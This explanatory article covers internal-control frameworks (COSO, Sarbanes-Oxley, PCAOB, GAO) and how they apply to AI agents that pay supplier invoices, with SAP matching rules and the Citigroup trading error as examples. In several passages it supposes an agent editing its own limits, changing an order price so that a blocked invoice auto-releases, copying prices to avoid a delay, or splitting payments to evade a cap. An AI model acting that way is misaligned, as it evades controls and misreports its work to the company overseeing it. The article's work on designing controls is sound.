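# Preventive, detective and corrective internal controls as templates for limiting AI agents

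## Internal control and its three kinds of control

Internal control is the process by which an organization's board, managers and staff keep its work, records and money in line with its objectives. Examples include the second signature on a large cheque, the lock on the stockroom door and the monthly comparison of a company's books with its bank statement. Accountants, auditors and legislators developed the practice over decades with human employees in mind. Companies now give some of the same work to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools, such as making payments or changing records, with little step-by-step human direction. Some controls work on an agent exactly as they work on a clerk, but others depend on habits and fears that an agent may not have.

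### The COSO framework

The standard account of internal control comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, or COSO. Five American associations of accountants, auditors and financial executives formed it in 1985 to sponsor the Treadway Commission, an inquiry into fraudulent financial reporting. COSO published its first framework in 1992 and revised it two decades later.

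COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013) defines internal control as a process that an organization's board, managers and other staff carry out to give reasonable assurance (a high but not absolute level of confidence) of meeting the organization's objectives. Those objectives cover operations (including protecting assets against loss), reporting and compliance with the law. COSO stresses that the process depends on what people do at every level, not only on manuals, systems and forms. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which writes the equivalent standards for federal agencies, says in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), "People are what make internal control work." AI agents challenge this reliance on people.

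COSO divides internal control into five components:

- The control environment consists of the standards, reporting lines and incentives that the people at the top establish, including the example they set.
- Risk assessment is the work of finding out what could keep the organization from its objectives and deciding how to manage it.
- Control activities are the specific actions that reduce those risks, such as approvals, reconciliations and restrictions on access.
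- Information and communication cover the flow of reliable data and clear instructions to everyone who has a part in control.
- Monitoring activities are the evaluations that show whether all five components exist and work, together with prompt reports of any weakness to someone who can fix it.

Most of the day-to-day limits a company would put on an agent are control activities. The other components still matter, because a spending limit does little good if nobody asked what the agent could do wrong, or if nobody revisits the limit when the agent's job grows.

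### What US law requires

COSO cannot require companies to have internal controls. That legal duty came earlier, in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which Congress passed after several hundred American companies had admitted to questionable or illegal payments. The Act is best known for banning bribes to foreign officials, but it also requires companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to keep accurate books and maintain internal accounting controls. Its requirements already cover most of the controls in use today. The controls must give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorization, that the company records them well enough to prepare its accounts and keep track of its assets, and that nobody gets access to assets without authorization. The company must also compare its records with its actual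 assets at reasonable intervals and act on any difference.

Congress went further after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. In section 302 of the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, it directed the SEC to make a company's chief executive and chief financial officer certify in every annual and quarterly report that, to their knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact. The two officers also accept responsibility for establishing and maintaining internal controls and state that they have evaluated them within the previous 90 days. They must tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant deficiencies in the controls and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls.

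Section 404 (*15 USC 7262*) also requires management to state in the annual report that it is responsible for adequate controls over financial reporting, and to assess whether they were effective at year-end. The company's outside auditor must then report on the controls, though Congress has since exempted smaller companies from this requirement.

Auditors do this work under *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the audit regulator that Sarbanes-Oxley created. The standard is narrower than COSO's framework because it covers only controls over financial reporting. Auditors cannot call those controls effective if they find even one material weakness, meaning a reasonable possibility that the controls would fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement. The PCAOB also tells auditors to use the same recognized framework as management, and the standard's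 model audit report gives COSO's as its example, which has given a voluntary framework considerable legal weight.

These duties are the same whether people or software process the transactions. If a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, its chief financial officer still certifies the controls over those payments.

### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

Controls are usually sorted by when they act. A preventive control acts before an error or abuse takes effect, as when payment software refuses to send money to an unknown bank account. A detective control finds an error or abuse after it has happened. For example, an employee might check last month's payments for duplicates. A corrective control undoes or limits the damage, or repairs the weakness that allowed it. Examples include recovering an overpayment and cancelling a login that somebody misused.

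The main American standards name only preventive and detective controls. In paragraph A8 of AS 2201, the PCAOB says that controls over financial reporting may be either kind, and that an effective system often combines them. GAO names the same two kinds in paragraph 10.10 of its 2025 standards, known as the Green Book, which federal executive agencies have had to follow since fiscal year 2026. GAO treats correction as part of detection, defining a detective control as one that discovers an unintended event and corrects it in time. By that definition, a control that finds errors nobody fixes is a poor detective control. GAO adds that the correction may address the event itself or the flaw in the process that led to it.

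Other bodies treat corrective controls as a separate kind. Shared Assessments' *Corrective Control* (2021) reprints a glossary entry in which US bank examiners define a corrective control as a technique for lessening the impact of adverse events. COSO's 2013 framework mentions only preventive and detective control activities, but its guidance *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) advises organizations to design "preventive, detective, and corrective controls" for each significant risk.

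Treating correction as a separate kind of control, rather than as part of detection, matters once an agent can move money. Combining the two does little harm in financial reporting, because a misstatement found before the accounts are issued usually needs only a new entry in the books. But a company may detect a wrong payment within the hour and still be unable to correct it, because it can't get the money back.

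Timing is also an ambiguous criterion. COSO places a preventive control at the moment when an event would first occur, and a detective control after the first processing but before the larger process has finished. Suppose an agent approves an invoice on Monday for payment on Friday, and an employee checks it on Wednesday. The check is detective with respect to the approval but preventive with respect to the payment. The international security standard ISO/IEC 27002 draws the line differently. According to the compliance firm Schellman, a detective control under that standard acts when a threat occurs and a corrective control acts afterwards. The labels are clear only once the event is specified, and for a company paying its suppliers, the natural event is the money leaving the bank account.

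### Mechanical blocks and controls that depend on people

Controls with the same timing can work in different ways. Some are mechanical blocks that make an action impossible to complete, whatever the actor wants or believes. Others work only if a person notices something, cares about the rule, or fears being caught.

Preventive controls can depend on people, just as detective controls can, and some of them block nothing. For example, a staff handbook may forbid anyone to spend more than $5,000 without a manager's approval. Accountants class such a rule as preventive, and UC Davis' *Internal controls glossary terms* puts policies, procedures and training in the same preventive list as the physical security of assets. But an employee with a company card can break the rule in a few seconds. It prevents overspending only to the extent that employees know it and choose to obey, whether out of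 conscience or worry about their jobs. ISO/IEC (2022) similarly states in the introduction to the security standard that a policy by itself "can only maintain risk", while compliance with the policy can change the risk.

If the payment software enforces the same $5,000 limit, a larger payment fails without a manager's approval. The amount and the timing are unchanged, but the limit no longer depends on the employee's opinion of it.

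Official guidance often doesn't distinguish controls that block an action from controls that only forbid or discourage it. GAO says that managers can communicate an authorization by assigning capabilities to a person's login, or by signature or another form of express approval. Either may be enough for a trustworthy clerk. But when an AI agent's motives and reliability are uncertain, the login still restricts what it can do, while the agent may not follow a signed memo. GAO's examples of physical security also mix the two kinds, listing locked doors and turnstiles alongside alarms and cameras, though cameras only deter people who mind being filmed.

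The two ways of sorting controls overlap in one direction, because a mechanical block is always preventive with respect to the action it blocks. An action can't be blocked after it has happened, so a detective control is never a block, even when it runs without human help. COSO gives the example of software that compares the prices on all purchase orders with a master list and reports the differences to a purchasing supervisor. The comparison is automatic and covers every order, but it is useful only if the supervisor reads the report. A corrective control may or may not be a block. Cancelling an agent's login blocks its next payment, but recovering the last one may depend on the recipient's goodwill.

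Blocks are attractive because they don't require a theory of the agent's goals, but they have two weaknesses. First, a block stops only what its designers thought to specify, so a $5,000 limit lets through a $4,000 payment to the wrong supplier. Second, somebody can usually change the settings. COSO warns that without proper restrictions on access, people can override the other controls in a process. Similarly, if an agent can edit its own spending limit, the company is again relying on the agent to respect that limit.

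### One invoice from order to payment

Paying suppliers illustrates these controls well because the work is routine, real money is at stake, and companies have been tightening the process for a long time. Organizations are also already considering giving this work to AI. COSO lists matching supplier invoices to purchase orders among its examples of what generative AI can do, and describes agents that carry out multi-step tasks with minimal human input.

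An agent plans and adapts its steps towards a goal, while older office "bots" repeat a fixed sequence of clicks and rules. This makes an agent useful for invoices that arrive in odd formats or with pieces missing, but nobody has written down in advance exactly what it will do. COSO warns that the outputs of such systems are probabilistic and can be wrong even when stated confidently, and advises organizations to treat them as claims that need checking. KPMG's *COSO releases Gen AI roadmap* (2026) distinguishes this type of guidance, which helps organizations apply the existing framework, from the framework itself.

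Suppose a company pays 10,000 supplier invoices a month, or nearly 500 every working day. They average $2,000 each, for a monthly total of $20 million. An AI agent reads the invoices, checks them against other records, schedules the payments and enters them in the ledger, the company's main accounting record. Employees still order and receive the goods and maintain the list of approved suppliers.

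One of those invoices is for 400 cartons at $5 each. When the company took on the carton supplier, an employee verified the supplier's bank details and entered them in the approved list. The payment software sends money only to accounts on that list, and the agent's login allows it to read the list but not change it. These restrictions are preventive controls, and they work mechanically. Even if a forged email convinced the agent that the supplier had changed banks, the agent could not send money to the new account. It could still pass the request to an employee, who might fall for the same forgery.

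A warehouse manager orders the cartons, and a supervisor approves the order. The approval is also preventive, but it works only if the supervisor reads the order and would object to a bad one. If the software refuses to issue an order without the approval, that refusal is a block, but it guarantees only that somebody clicked to approve the order.

When the cartons arrive, a warehouse clerk counts them and records a delivery of 400. This count is another preventive control on the payment, and it works only if the clerk counts properly.

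When the invoice arrives by email, the agent takes over and reads off the supplier, invoice number, quantity and price. The software rejects any invoice whose supplier and number match one already in the system, but this doesn't catch a duplicate bill with a new number. The software then compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice, which accountants call a three-way match. COSO describes a system that automatically approves an invoice for payment if its unit price is within a set tolerance of the price on the order, and flags it for investigation if it is not. With a tolerance of 2%, a price of $5.08 per carton would pass, adding $32 to the whole order, while a price of $5.50 would be flagged.

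The type of control the match provides depends on who can release a flagged invoice. If only an employee in purchasing can release it, the match blocks the agent. If the agent can mark the difference as explained and continue, the match is closer to advice, and the company is relying on the agent's judgment just when something looks wrong.

Our invoice matches, so the agent schedules payment for Friday. Suppose the bank enforces the agent's authorization limit, the largest commitment it may make without someone else's approval, at $10,000. The limit would block a payment of $10,001, but this invoice is for only $2,000, so the money leaves the account on Friday without any employee having looked at the invoice.

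From here on, every control over this payment is detective or corrective. At the end of the month, an employee who has no part in making payments reconciles the ledger with the bank statement, which means comparing the two records and explaining every difference. If the agent had entered the payment in the ledger as $200, the reconciliation would reveal the mistake. But suppose the clerk, in a hurry, recorded a delivery of 400 cartons when only 300 came. The order and the invoice also list 400, so matching the three documents did not reveal the shortage. The reconciliation doesn't reveal it either, because the ledger and the bank statement both show $2,000. The shortage is found only when someone counts the stock and compares the count with the records.

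The company has then paid $500 for cartons it never received. It can correct its own stock records the same day, and it can have a second person count deliveries to fix the weakness that let the error through. To recover the $500, it has to persuade the supplier, weeks after the delivery, that 100 cartons were missing from the truck.

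## Controls built into software and controls carried out by people

Larger companies usually buy and pay through an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, a suite of business software in which every department works from the same records. When a warehouse clerk records a delivery, the accounts department can see it at once, and the software can compare it with the order and the supplier's invoice. Clerks used to make these checks on paper, but now the software mostly does them.

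GAO classifies controls by how much of the work software does. Application controls are automated checks in business software on its inputs, processing and outputs. People perform manual controls without relying on the organization's technology. GAO also describes a hybrid, the user control, in which a person works through the software or acts on information from it. Examples include a manager approving a purchase in an automated workflow and an employee following up incidents flagged in a system log.

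### The three-way match, step by step

The carton invoice passed a three-way match, which compares the order, the delivery record (or goods receipt) and the invoice. This match shows how detailed an application control can be. SAP, a German seller of ERP software, treats posting the invoice as the final step of purchasing. Payment is a separate function, so the match only determines whether a later payment run may include the invoice.

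SAP's *Entering Invoices with Variances* describes several comparisons that the software makes:

- For quantity, it subtracts what the supplier has already invoiced from what the warehouse has received, and compares the remainder with the new invoice.
- For price, it divides the invoice amount by the quantity and compares the result with the price on the order.
- For timing, it checks whether the invoice came in before the agreed delivery date.

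Very small differences are not worth an employee's time, so the company sets tolerance limits for each kind of difference. If a value falls below a lower limit, the software displays a message but does not block payment. If a value exceeds an upper limit, the software still posts the invoice, which records the debt in the ledger, but blocks payment. One line above the upper limit blocks the whole invoice. A company that wants to stop every overcharge can set the upper limit to zero.

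Unlike the 2% price tolerance in the carton example, SAP's absolute limit on quantity is a sum of money, so a limit of $50 would let through ten extra cartons at $5 but not one extra printer at $500. For timing, the software multiplies the invoice amount by the number of days early, so a $2,000 invoice that arrives three days early counts the same as a $6,000 invoice that arrives one day early.

The quantity comparison also catches some duplicates. If the carton supplier sends its bill again under a new invoice number, the software blocks it because the supplier has already invoiced all 400 cartons the warehouse received. This protection covers only purchases with an order and a delivery record, and legal and electricity bills often have neither. For invoices without an order, SAP's *Amount of an Invoice Item* suggests blocking large amounts until someone has checked them.

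In the procedure described in SAP's *Releasing Invoices*, the payment block is just a letter R in one field of the supplier's accounting entry, and releasing the invoice deletes the letter.

SAP's *Releasing Blocked Invoices* describes automatic and manual ways to release a blocked invoice. In an automatic release, the software checks whether each reason for the block still holds. If the supplier billed for 400 cartons and only 300 had come, the block lapses when the other 100 arrive. With the scheduled jobs SAP recommends, ordinary software could already take a routine invoice from receipt to release without AI or any work by the accounts staff.

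Automatic release also lifts a price block if someone changes the price on the order. An agent with permission to edit orders could raise the carton price from $5.00 to $5.50, and the next scheduled job would release the overpriced invoice even though the agent had not touched the invoice or the block.

In a manual release, a person looks through the list of blocked invoices and deletes individual reasons for a block or releases a whole invoice. Administrators can restrict which reasons each user may delete, and can give a user view-only access to the list. The match constrains the agent in our company only if the agent's login has view-only access to the list and cannot change orders or delivery records.

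### Input checks and duplicate invoices

Some application controls check the data itself before any matching. GAO's examples include validation rules that catch erroneous values before processing, checks that numbered transactions form a complete sequence, and comparisons of a file's total with a separate control total. Validation rules would reject an invoice for minus 400 cartons or one dated 2062. They can't detect a number that is plausible but false, so they would have missed the short delivery of cartons too.

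In the public cloud version of SAP's ERP, the check for duplicate invoices flags an invoice only if every field on a configured list matches an earlier one, according to SAP's *Change Duplicate Invoice Check From AND to OR Condition For Supplier Invoices*. Customers can change some of the fields, but they can't set the check to flag an invoice when any one of them matches. If the list contains the supplier, date, amount and invoice number, a bill that the supplier resends with a new date would get past the check.

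A company must switch on SAP's duplicate invoice check for each supplier, and can set it to give either an error or a warning, according to SAP's *Supplier Invoice Duplication Check*. An error stops the invoice, while a warning only advises the person entering it, so the same check can be an automatic block at one company and a reminder at another.

An AI agent may bypass the duplicate invoice check because of how it enters invoices. Software normally posts invoices through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs exchange data without anyone filling in a screen. SAP's *No Duplicate Invoice Check for API Posting* states that the standard check does not run on these invoices. SAP considers this correct because it designed the check to stop users from accidentally entering the same invoice twice. It advises customers to build their own check that runs before the API call.

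The duplicate check depends on a human worker, though it doesn't appear to. If our company replaced its clerks with an agent that posts through the API, it could lose this check without anyone changing a setting. The three-way match would still stop duplicate bills for goods, but not for rent, legal advice or anything else that involves no delivery.

### The same match done by hand

A clerk can perform the match without software by comparing the order, the delivery note and the invoice, then initialing the invoice if they agree. If each invoice took five minutes, checking 10,000 a month would take more than 830 hours, or full-time work for about five people. Clerks also get tired, skip steps before a deadline and accept excuses from suppliers they like. The PCAOB counts lapses in judgment and other human failures among the inherent limitations of internal control.

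Still, a clerk can notice things that no rule covers. A clerk who walked past a full warehouse that morning might find the third carton order in a month odd. The software would approve the payment because the three records agree.

Software checks the last invoice of the month the same way as the first, and a supplier can't persuade it to make an exception. But it applies a wrong rule just as consistently. If someone types 20% instead of 2% into the tolerance setting, overcharges of up to 20% will pass on every invoice until someone notices. Five clerks checking invoices by hand would be unlikely to all make that mistake on the same day.

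Most companies use the hybrid. The software matches every invoice and lists the blocked ones, and an employee in purchasing investigates the list. GAO notes that one can regard this arrangement as two controls, a manual one that relies on an automated one. Either can fail. The employee may clear the list without investigating it, or the software may wrongly leave an invoice off the list, in which case even a careful employee will not find it.

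### Why auditors rely on automated controls

Auditors need more evidence that a control is effective when there is more risk that it will fail and that a material weakness will result. In paragraph .47 of AS 2201, the PCAOB lists factors that affect this risk, including the control's complexity, the judgment it requires, the competence of the people who perform it, and whether it relies on an individual or is automated. The PCAOB says an automated control would generally be lower risk if the relevant general IT controls are effective.

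An auditor needs only a few trials to test a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input. To test the 2% tolerance, the auditor could enter one invoice at $5.08 per carton and another at $5.50. If the software accepts the lower price and blocks the higher one, it will do the same next month, as long as nobody changes it. A clerk who handles both invoices correctly on Tuesday may make a mistake on Friday, so the auditor has to examine many more of the clerk's decisions.

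Auditors can carry a test result for an automated control over from one year to the next, which the PCAOB calls benchmarking and covers in paragraphs B28 to B33. The auditor tests the control once to establish a baseline. In a later year, the auditor may conclude, without repeating the test, that the control still works. To do so, the auditor must verify that the control has not changed since the baseline and must keep testing the company's controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations, which must be effective.

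Benchmarking suits stable software in which the auditor can trace the control to a specific program. A reliable report of when the company's programs were last compiled (turned from source code into working software) is useful evidence that nobody has altered them. Benchmarking works especially well for purchased software if the vendor doesn't let customers modify the code.

A baseline does not last indefinitely, because the business can change even when the program does not. In the PCAOB's example, a control designed on the assumption that a file contains only positive amounts is no longer effective once credits (negative amounts) begin to appear in the account.

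### General IT controls

Both the lower risk rating and benchmarking rely on general IT controls, which govern access, changes and operations in the systems that application controls depend on. Anyone who can change an application control's tolerance or code can change what it does, so general IT controls cover who may log in as an administrator, who must approve a change to a program, and how the company tests the change before using it. GAO describes them as creating a suitable environment for the other controls.

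Settings need as much protection as code. The PCAOB warns that an automated control may depend on tables, data and parameters, such as the table of rates that a program uses to calculate interest. The tolerance in the three-way match is one such parameter. Somebody could raise it from 2% to 10% without altering the program. The program's compilation date would stay the same, so an auditor who checked only that date would miss the change.

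Our company spends about $20 million a month, so a 2% price tolerance could let roughly $400,000 of overcharges a month pass the match unflagged. A 10% tolerance could let $2 million pass.

General IT controls have always been important for this reason, but companies could usually assume that the clerk processing invoices had neither the skill nor the access to reconfigure the system. They can't assume this about an AI agent that writes code well and may hold technical credentials to do its job.

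### Instructions, enforced checks and models that do the checking

A company can give an AI agent the same rule in very different forms. One is a sentence in the agent's prompt, the instructions given to the language model, such as "never pay an invoice priced more than 2% above the order." This resembles a line in a policy manual. The model will probably follow the rule, but it may misinterpret it, stop applying it during a long task, or make an exception because an email seems to justify one.

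If the company puts the rule in code outside the model, the rule resembles an application control. Even if the agent decides that $5.50 is a fair price and tries to pay it, the software will block the payment. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, Song (2026) bases a method for managing company agents on this separation. The model proposes an action, and software outside the model authorizes and executes it. Song adds that an agent must not be able to get around a refusal by using another tool or another agent.

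Song's paper presents a method and reports no controlled experiment, but *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) provides some direct evidence on the effect of enforcement. Models with only a written instruction to require approval permitted 78.1% of dangerous operations. When checks were enforced outside the model, 7.7% of harmful attempts succeeded, and the checks wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. The 78.1% and 7.7% figures come from different sets of cases, and the operations were computer commands rather than payments, so the results are better evidence that enforcement helps than of how much it helps.

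A company might also give the language model the three documents and ask it whether they match. This control is automated but not deterministic, so it is neither an ordinary application control nor a policy manual. Song points out that a model's output can vary between runs even with its randomness setting at zero, because of rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers group requests together. When Jing gave models the same case repeatedly at that setting, the runs agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time. Those cases involved judging whether to allow an operation, and a model would probably be more consistent when comparing two prices, but an auditor can rely on an ordinary program to compare them the same way every time.

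This variability undermines the reasoning behind benchmarking. An auditor who saw the model handle invoices at $5.08 and $5.50 correctly would have some evidence of how often it gets them right, but would not know what it will do with the next one. Song recommends a stricter test called pass^k, in which a case passes only if the model succeeds in all *k* trials. If the trials are independent and the model succeeds in each with probability *p*, the chance of passing is *p*^*k*. A model that is right 95% of the time would pass five trials in a row only about 77% of the time.

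It is also hard to show that the control has not changed. A provider may retire one version of a model and move its customers to another. Song notes that this can alter an agent's behavior without any change in code, and advises companies to test the replacement as they would any new release. The PCAOB's 2007 standard was written for conventional software, but by its criteria a language model looks like a poor candidate for benchmarking.

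It usually makes sense to let the model read untidy invoices and let the ERP do the match. The model's errors can still get through, because the ERP compares whatever the agent enters. If the order price is $5.00 and the invoice charges $5.50, but the agent enters $5.00, the match succeeds, whether the agent misread the page or copied the price from the order to avoid a delay. The company is fairly well protected here because its employees record the order and the delivery, and the agent enters only the invoice. If the agent recorded deliveries too, it could make almost any invoice match an open order.

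An agent may find no delivery record either because the cartons haven't arrived or because the warehouse system failed to respond. Song argues that a failed lookup should never become a default answer such as zero, and that an agent without the evidence it needs should stop or ask a person. The safest way to enforce this in the three-way match is to have the ERP hold every invoice for goods until it has a goods receipt.

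### COSO's 2026 guidance on generative AI

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) suggests controls for many uses of generative AI, though KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) cautions that the guidance does not cover every risk or control. Before assessing the risks, COSO says, organizations should ask whether generative AI is the right tool, since deterministic automation is sometimes more reliable. That advice fits the three-way match well.

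COSO sorts uses of generative AI into eight capability types by what the system does, because product names change too quickly to base controls on. The table applies each type to our company and gives one of COSO's suggested controls for it.

| Capability type | Example in the invoice company | Suggested control |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Reading the price from an emailed invoice | Human review of fields read with low confidence |
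| Data transformation and integration | Converting a supplier's units into the company's own | Automated tests for every conversion rule |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Matching invoices to orders | Approval by several people for configuration changes |
| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Sending each invoice to payment or to an employee | Simulation of routing changes before they go live |
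| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Forecasting next month's payments | Comparison of past forecasts with results |
| AI-powered monitoring and continuous review | Scanning payments for anomalies | Dual control over changes to detection rules |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarization | Summarizing supplier contracts | Citations that let a reviewer trace each claim |
| Human–AI collaboration | Helping an employee answer a supplier's question | Verification before the output enters official records |

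The invoice agent combines at least the first four types, and a company that examined each separately could miss errors that arise between them. KPMG therefore advises companies to follow the process from end to end, including the points where information passes from one step to the next.

COSO's most useful proposal is to treat prompts, the model's connections to data sources and the rules for transforming data as "governed configurations," each with a version history, an approval process and a plan for returning to the previous version. COSO also wants documented approval for changes to thresholds. In effect, it extends general IT controls to the language model. If a clerk needs approval to edit the tolerance table, an employee should also need approval to rewrite the sentence that tells the agent which invoices to question. Governing the prompt ensures that the company knows what the agent's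 instructions were and who changed them, but it does not make the prompt an enforced check, because the model can still fail to follow it.

Software can enforce a confidence threshold strictly and still let errors through, because the confidence score comes from a probabilistic system. In COSO's example, an agent may post matched items automatically only when its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold. If the model assigns high confidence to a wrong match, the software still allows the agent to post it. COSO's controls for this problem include validating the threshold, sampling results after any change to it and watching for changes in the model's behavior.

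COSO's guidance also helps classify hybrid controls, in which a person reviews a model's work. COSO says a company relies on AI when it uses the output as part of its evidence that a control over financial reporting works. If a model matches items and a manager approves the matches after seeing only the model's output, the company is relying on the model, and COSO expects it to document the prompt, configuration and model version. If an employee repeats the matching for all or a sample of the items, COSO does not count this as reliance and accepts less evidence about the model.

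Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* concludes that companies can't set up such a system and forget about it. It recommends tracking figures such as the number and size of transactions and how often people override the system. The faster errors can accumulate, the more often companies need to check. In one of COSO's cases, a legal team's quarterly monitoring revealed that a vendor's update had made its contract-reading tool less accurate, and the team restored the earlier version within 24 hours. Our invoice agent could process 30,000 invoices, worth $60 million, between quarterly checks.

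## Authorization limits

The bank let the agent pay the $2,000 carton invoice alone because the agent's authorization limit was $10,000. Such mechanical limits carry over easily from employees to agents. GAO calls authorization within set bounds the principal means of ensuring that an organization enters into only valid transactions.

### Delegation-of-authority tables

Companies usually record their limits in a delegation-of-authority table, which sets out who may commit how much, for what purpose, and who decides above that amount. Our company's table might look like this, with invented figures and a tighter limit for the agent:

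| Role | May approve an order up to | May release a payment up to | Who approves above that |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | No authority | $5,000 | Accounts payable manager |
| Accounts payable manager | No authority | $50,000 | Chief financial officer |
| Purchasing supervisor | $10,000 | No authority | Operations director |
| Operations director | $250,000 | No authority | Chief executive |
| Chief financial officer | No authority | $1 million | Chief executive |

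Under this table, the agent pays a $2,000 invoice on its own, sends a $7,000 invoice to the accounts payable manager, and cannot order anything. GAO adds that managers may require approval from several levels or units for riskier transactions. Our company could ask two managers to approve the first payment to any new supplier, whatever the amount.

The table is only a policy until software enforces it, and where the software enforces it determines which payments are covered. A limit in the agent's invoice tool doesn't apply to payments the agent makes through the bank's website or with a company card. A limit at the bank covers every payment from that account, whichever tool the agent used. The company also has to keep the limits in the software consistent with the table. GAO tells managers to review system credentials regularly, since an employee who changes jobs may keep the old job's limit.

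### Limits on single payments and on totals

A limit of $5,000 per payment caps the size of a single mistake but not the number of mistakes. At a company that spends $20 million a month, an agent under this limit could still make 10,000 payments of $5,000, for a total of $50 million, and the limit wouldn't prevent it from making more.

The company therefore also needs a cumulative daily cap. It normally pays out a little under $1 million each working day, so a cap of $1.5 million leaves room for busy days. If the agent went wrong and sent $5,000 at a time, the bank would stop it after 300 payments. The company could lose at most $1.5 million a day, and the total loss would depend on how many days passed before someone noticed.

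A tighter cap would reduce the possible loss but delay more legitimate payments. With a daily cap of $1 million, if $1.3 million of invoices were due one day, $300,000 would have to wait for a manager's approval. A company that paid all its suppliers on Fridays would need a cap of about $5 million that day but could set it close to zero on the other four weekdays.

The cap's protection also depends on how the software counts payments. If the total resets at midnight, the agent could pay $1.5 million at 11:50 p.m. and another $1.5 million at 12:10 a.m. A sliding window, which adds up payments from the previous 24 hours, prevents this. If the total is $1,495,000 and the software checks two $5,000 payments at the same moment, each fits within the cap, but together they exceed it. The software therefore has to check each payment and add it to the total in a single step.

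### Splitting a purchase

Splitting a large payment into smaller ones defeats a limit on single payments. If a machine costs $12,000 and the agent may pay only $5,000 at a time, three invoices of $4,000 will pass. Employees have long split payments to avoid asking for approval, and suppliers may offer to bill that way. An agent might do the same without any intent to deceive, because it has a bill to pay, the software has blocked the $12,000 payment, and smaller payments go through.

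Splitting an order to fit under a limit is sometimes legitimate. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a penalty decision by the UK bank supervisor, describes a 2018 case in which a stock exchange rejected a Citigroup order for exceeding its €20 million limit on a single order. Citigroup's staff divided the order in two and resubmitted both parts. The first part, for 2 million shares with no limit on price, reached the closing auction, but the second part and a matching sale did not. The unbalanced purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The exchange's limit applied to each order, not to the total Citigroup could buy. Splitting large orders was normal practice, and Citigroup later automated it.

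To catch splitting, a company can limit the total paid to each supplier over a period. The software approves a payment only if

*new payment + payments to that supplier in the past 30 days ≤ supplier's cap*

With a $5,000 cap on a supplier's total invoices, the first $4,000 invoice for the machine would pass and the second would go to a manager. The same cap would be a nuisance for a supplier that bills $2,000 every week, so the company would base each supplier's cap on its usual billing. Someone could still avoid the cap by spreading the invoices over several months or several related suppliers, which is harder to catch with a simple sum.

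Supplier caps also do not replace an overall cap. With 1,000 approved suppliers and a cap of $50,000 a month for each, the agent could again spend $50 million a month. The payments vendor Dakota gives each payee a separate budget, so adding a payee raises the total the agent can spend even though nobody has approved a larger amount. Dakota therefore requires a ceiling on the total amount or number of payments before a customer can add a payee. Replacing one payee with another counts as adding, because the new payee starts with an unspent budget.

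Companies can make the same mistake with agents. If our company ran five copies of its agent and gave each a daily cap of $1.5 million, it could lose $7.5 million in a day. A single daily cap on the bank account would prevent this because it would limit the combined total for all five copies.

### Hard and soft limits: Citigroup's mistaken order

A hard limit stops a transaction, while a soft limit produces a warning that the user can dismiss. Citigroup's London trading business had both kinds on May 2, 2022, when one of its traders set out to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million.

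The order screen had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. According to the *Final Notice* (2024), a penalty decision by the UK's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, this created $444 billion of orders in 349 stocks. The trader checked the value in another field, but a price feed was down and the software had substituted a price of minus one, so the field showed minus 58 million, about what the trader expected.

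The software then displayed 711 warnings in a single box, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 hard blocks among them, and the rest were soft warnings. The hard blocks stopped any order for a single stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The soft warnings covered single-stock orders above $50 million, orders that were large relative to normal trading in the stock, and baskets worth more than $100 million. The trader clicked a button to override all the soft warnings without scrolling through them. A final box gave the value of the remaining basket as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK."

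| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by the trading system after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still open when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares actually sold | Parts of 283 orders | $1.4 billion |

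The sale coincided with a brief fall of just over 4% in an index of European shares, and it cost Citigroup $48 million. The two regulators later fined the firm a total of almost £62 million for failings in its trading controls. The PRA's fine covered failings over a four-year period.

The hard blocks worked, but they checked each stock separately. The 291 orders that passed them averaged about $670 million, far below the $2 billion limit. London had no hard limit on the total value of a basket, though Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled the whole order. Eleven days after the incident, Citigroup added a $4 billion basket limit there and cut the limit for a single stock to $250 million. The new basket limit was almost 70 times what the trader had meant to sell, so it would stop only extremely large errors, and a smaller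 one could still lose a lot of money.

The soft limit on the basket's total failed differently. The software could not calculate the total without market data, and the trader dismissed the message about this along with the others. A hard limit would have needed a rule for missing data, and the safe rule is to refuse the basket.

Limits can also go out of date. The trading system suspended sales of a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it until after the incident. The FCA found that the old threshold would have suspended more of the orders.

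The PRA observed that traders could easily have "clicked through" the warnings. An AI agent could read all 711 in seconds, but it could also decide that they didn't apply. A soft limit restrains the agent only if someone else has to clear the warning, as with a flagged invoice.

### Authorization checks before an agent acts

An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function, such as paying a given supplier $2,000. A company can put a delegation table between the request and the function. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes a specification for this called the Open Agent Passport. The software takes the tool call, the company's rules for that kind of action, and a signed "passport" listing what the agent may do and up to what amount. It then works through these checks:

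1. If the passport is not active, or doesn't list this kind of action, the software refuses the call.
2. If the company has no rules for the action, or the rules demand stronger proof of identity than the agent has, the software refuses.
3. If the request breaks a rule, for example by exceeding the payment limit or naming a supplier who is not on the list, the software refuses.
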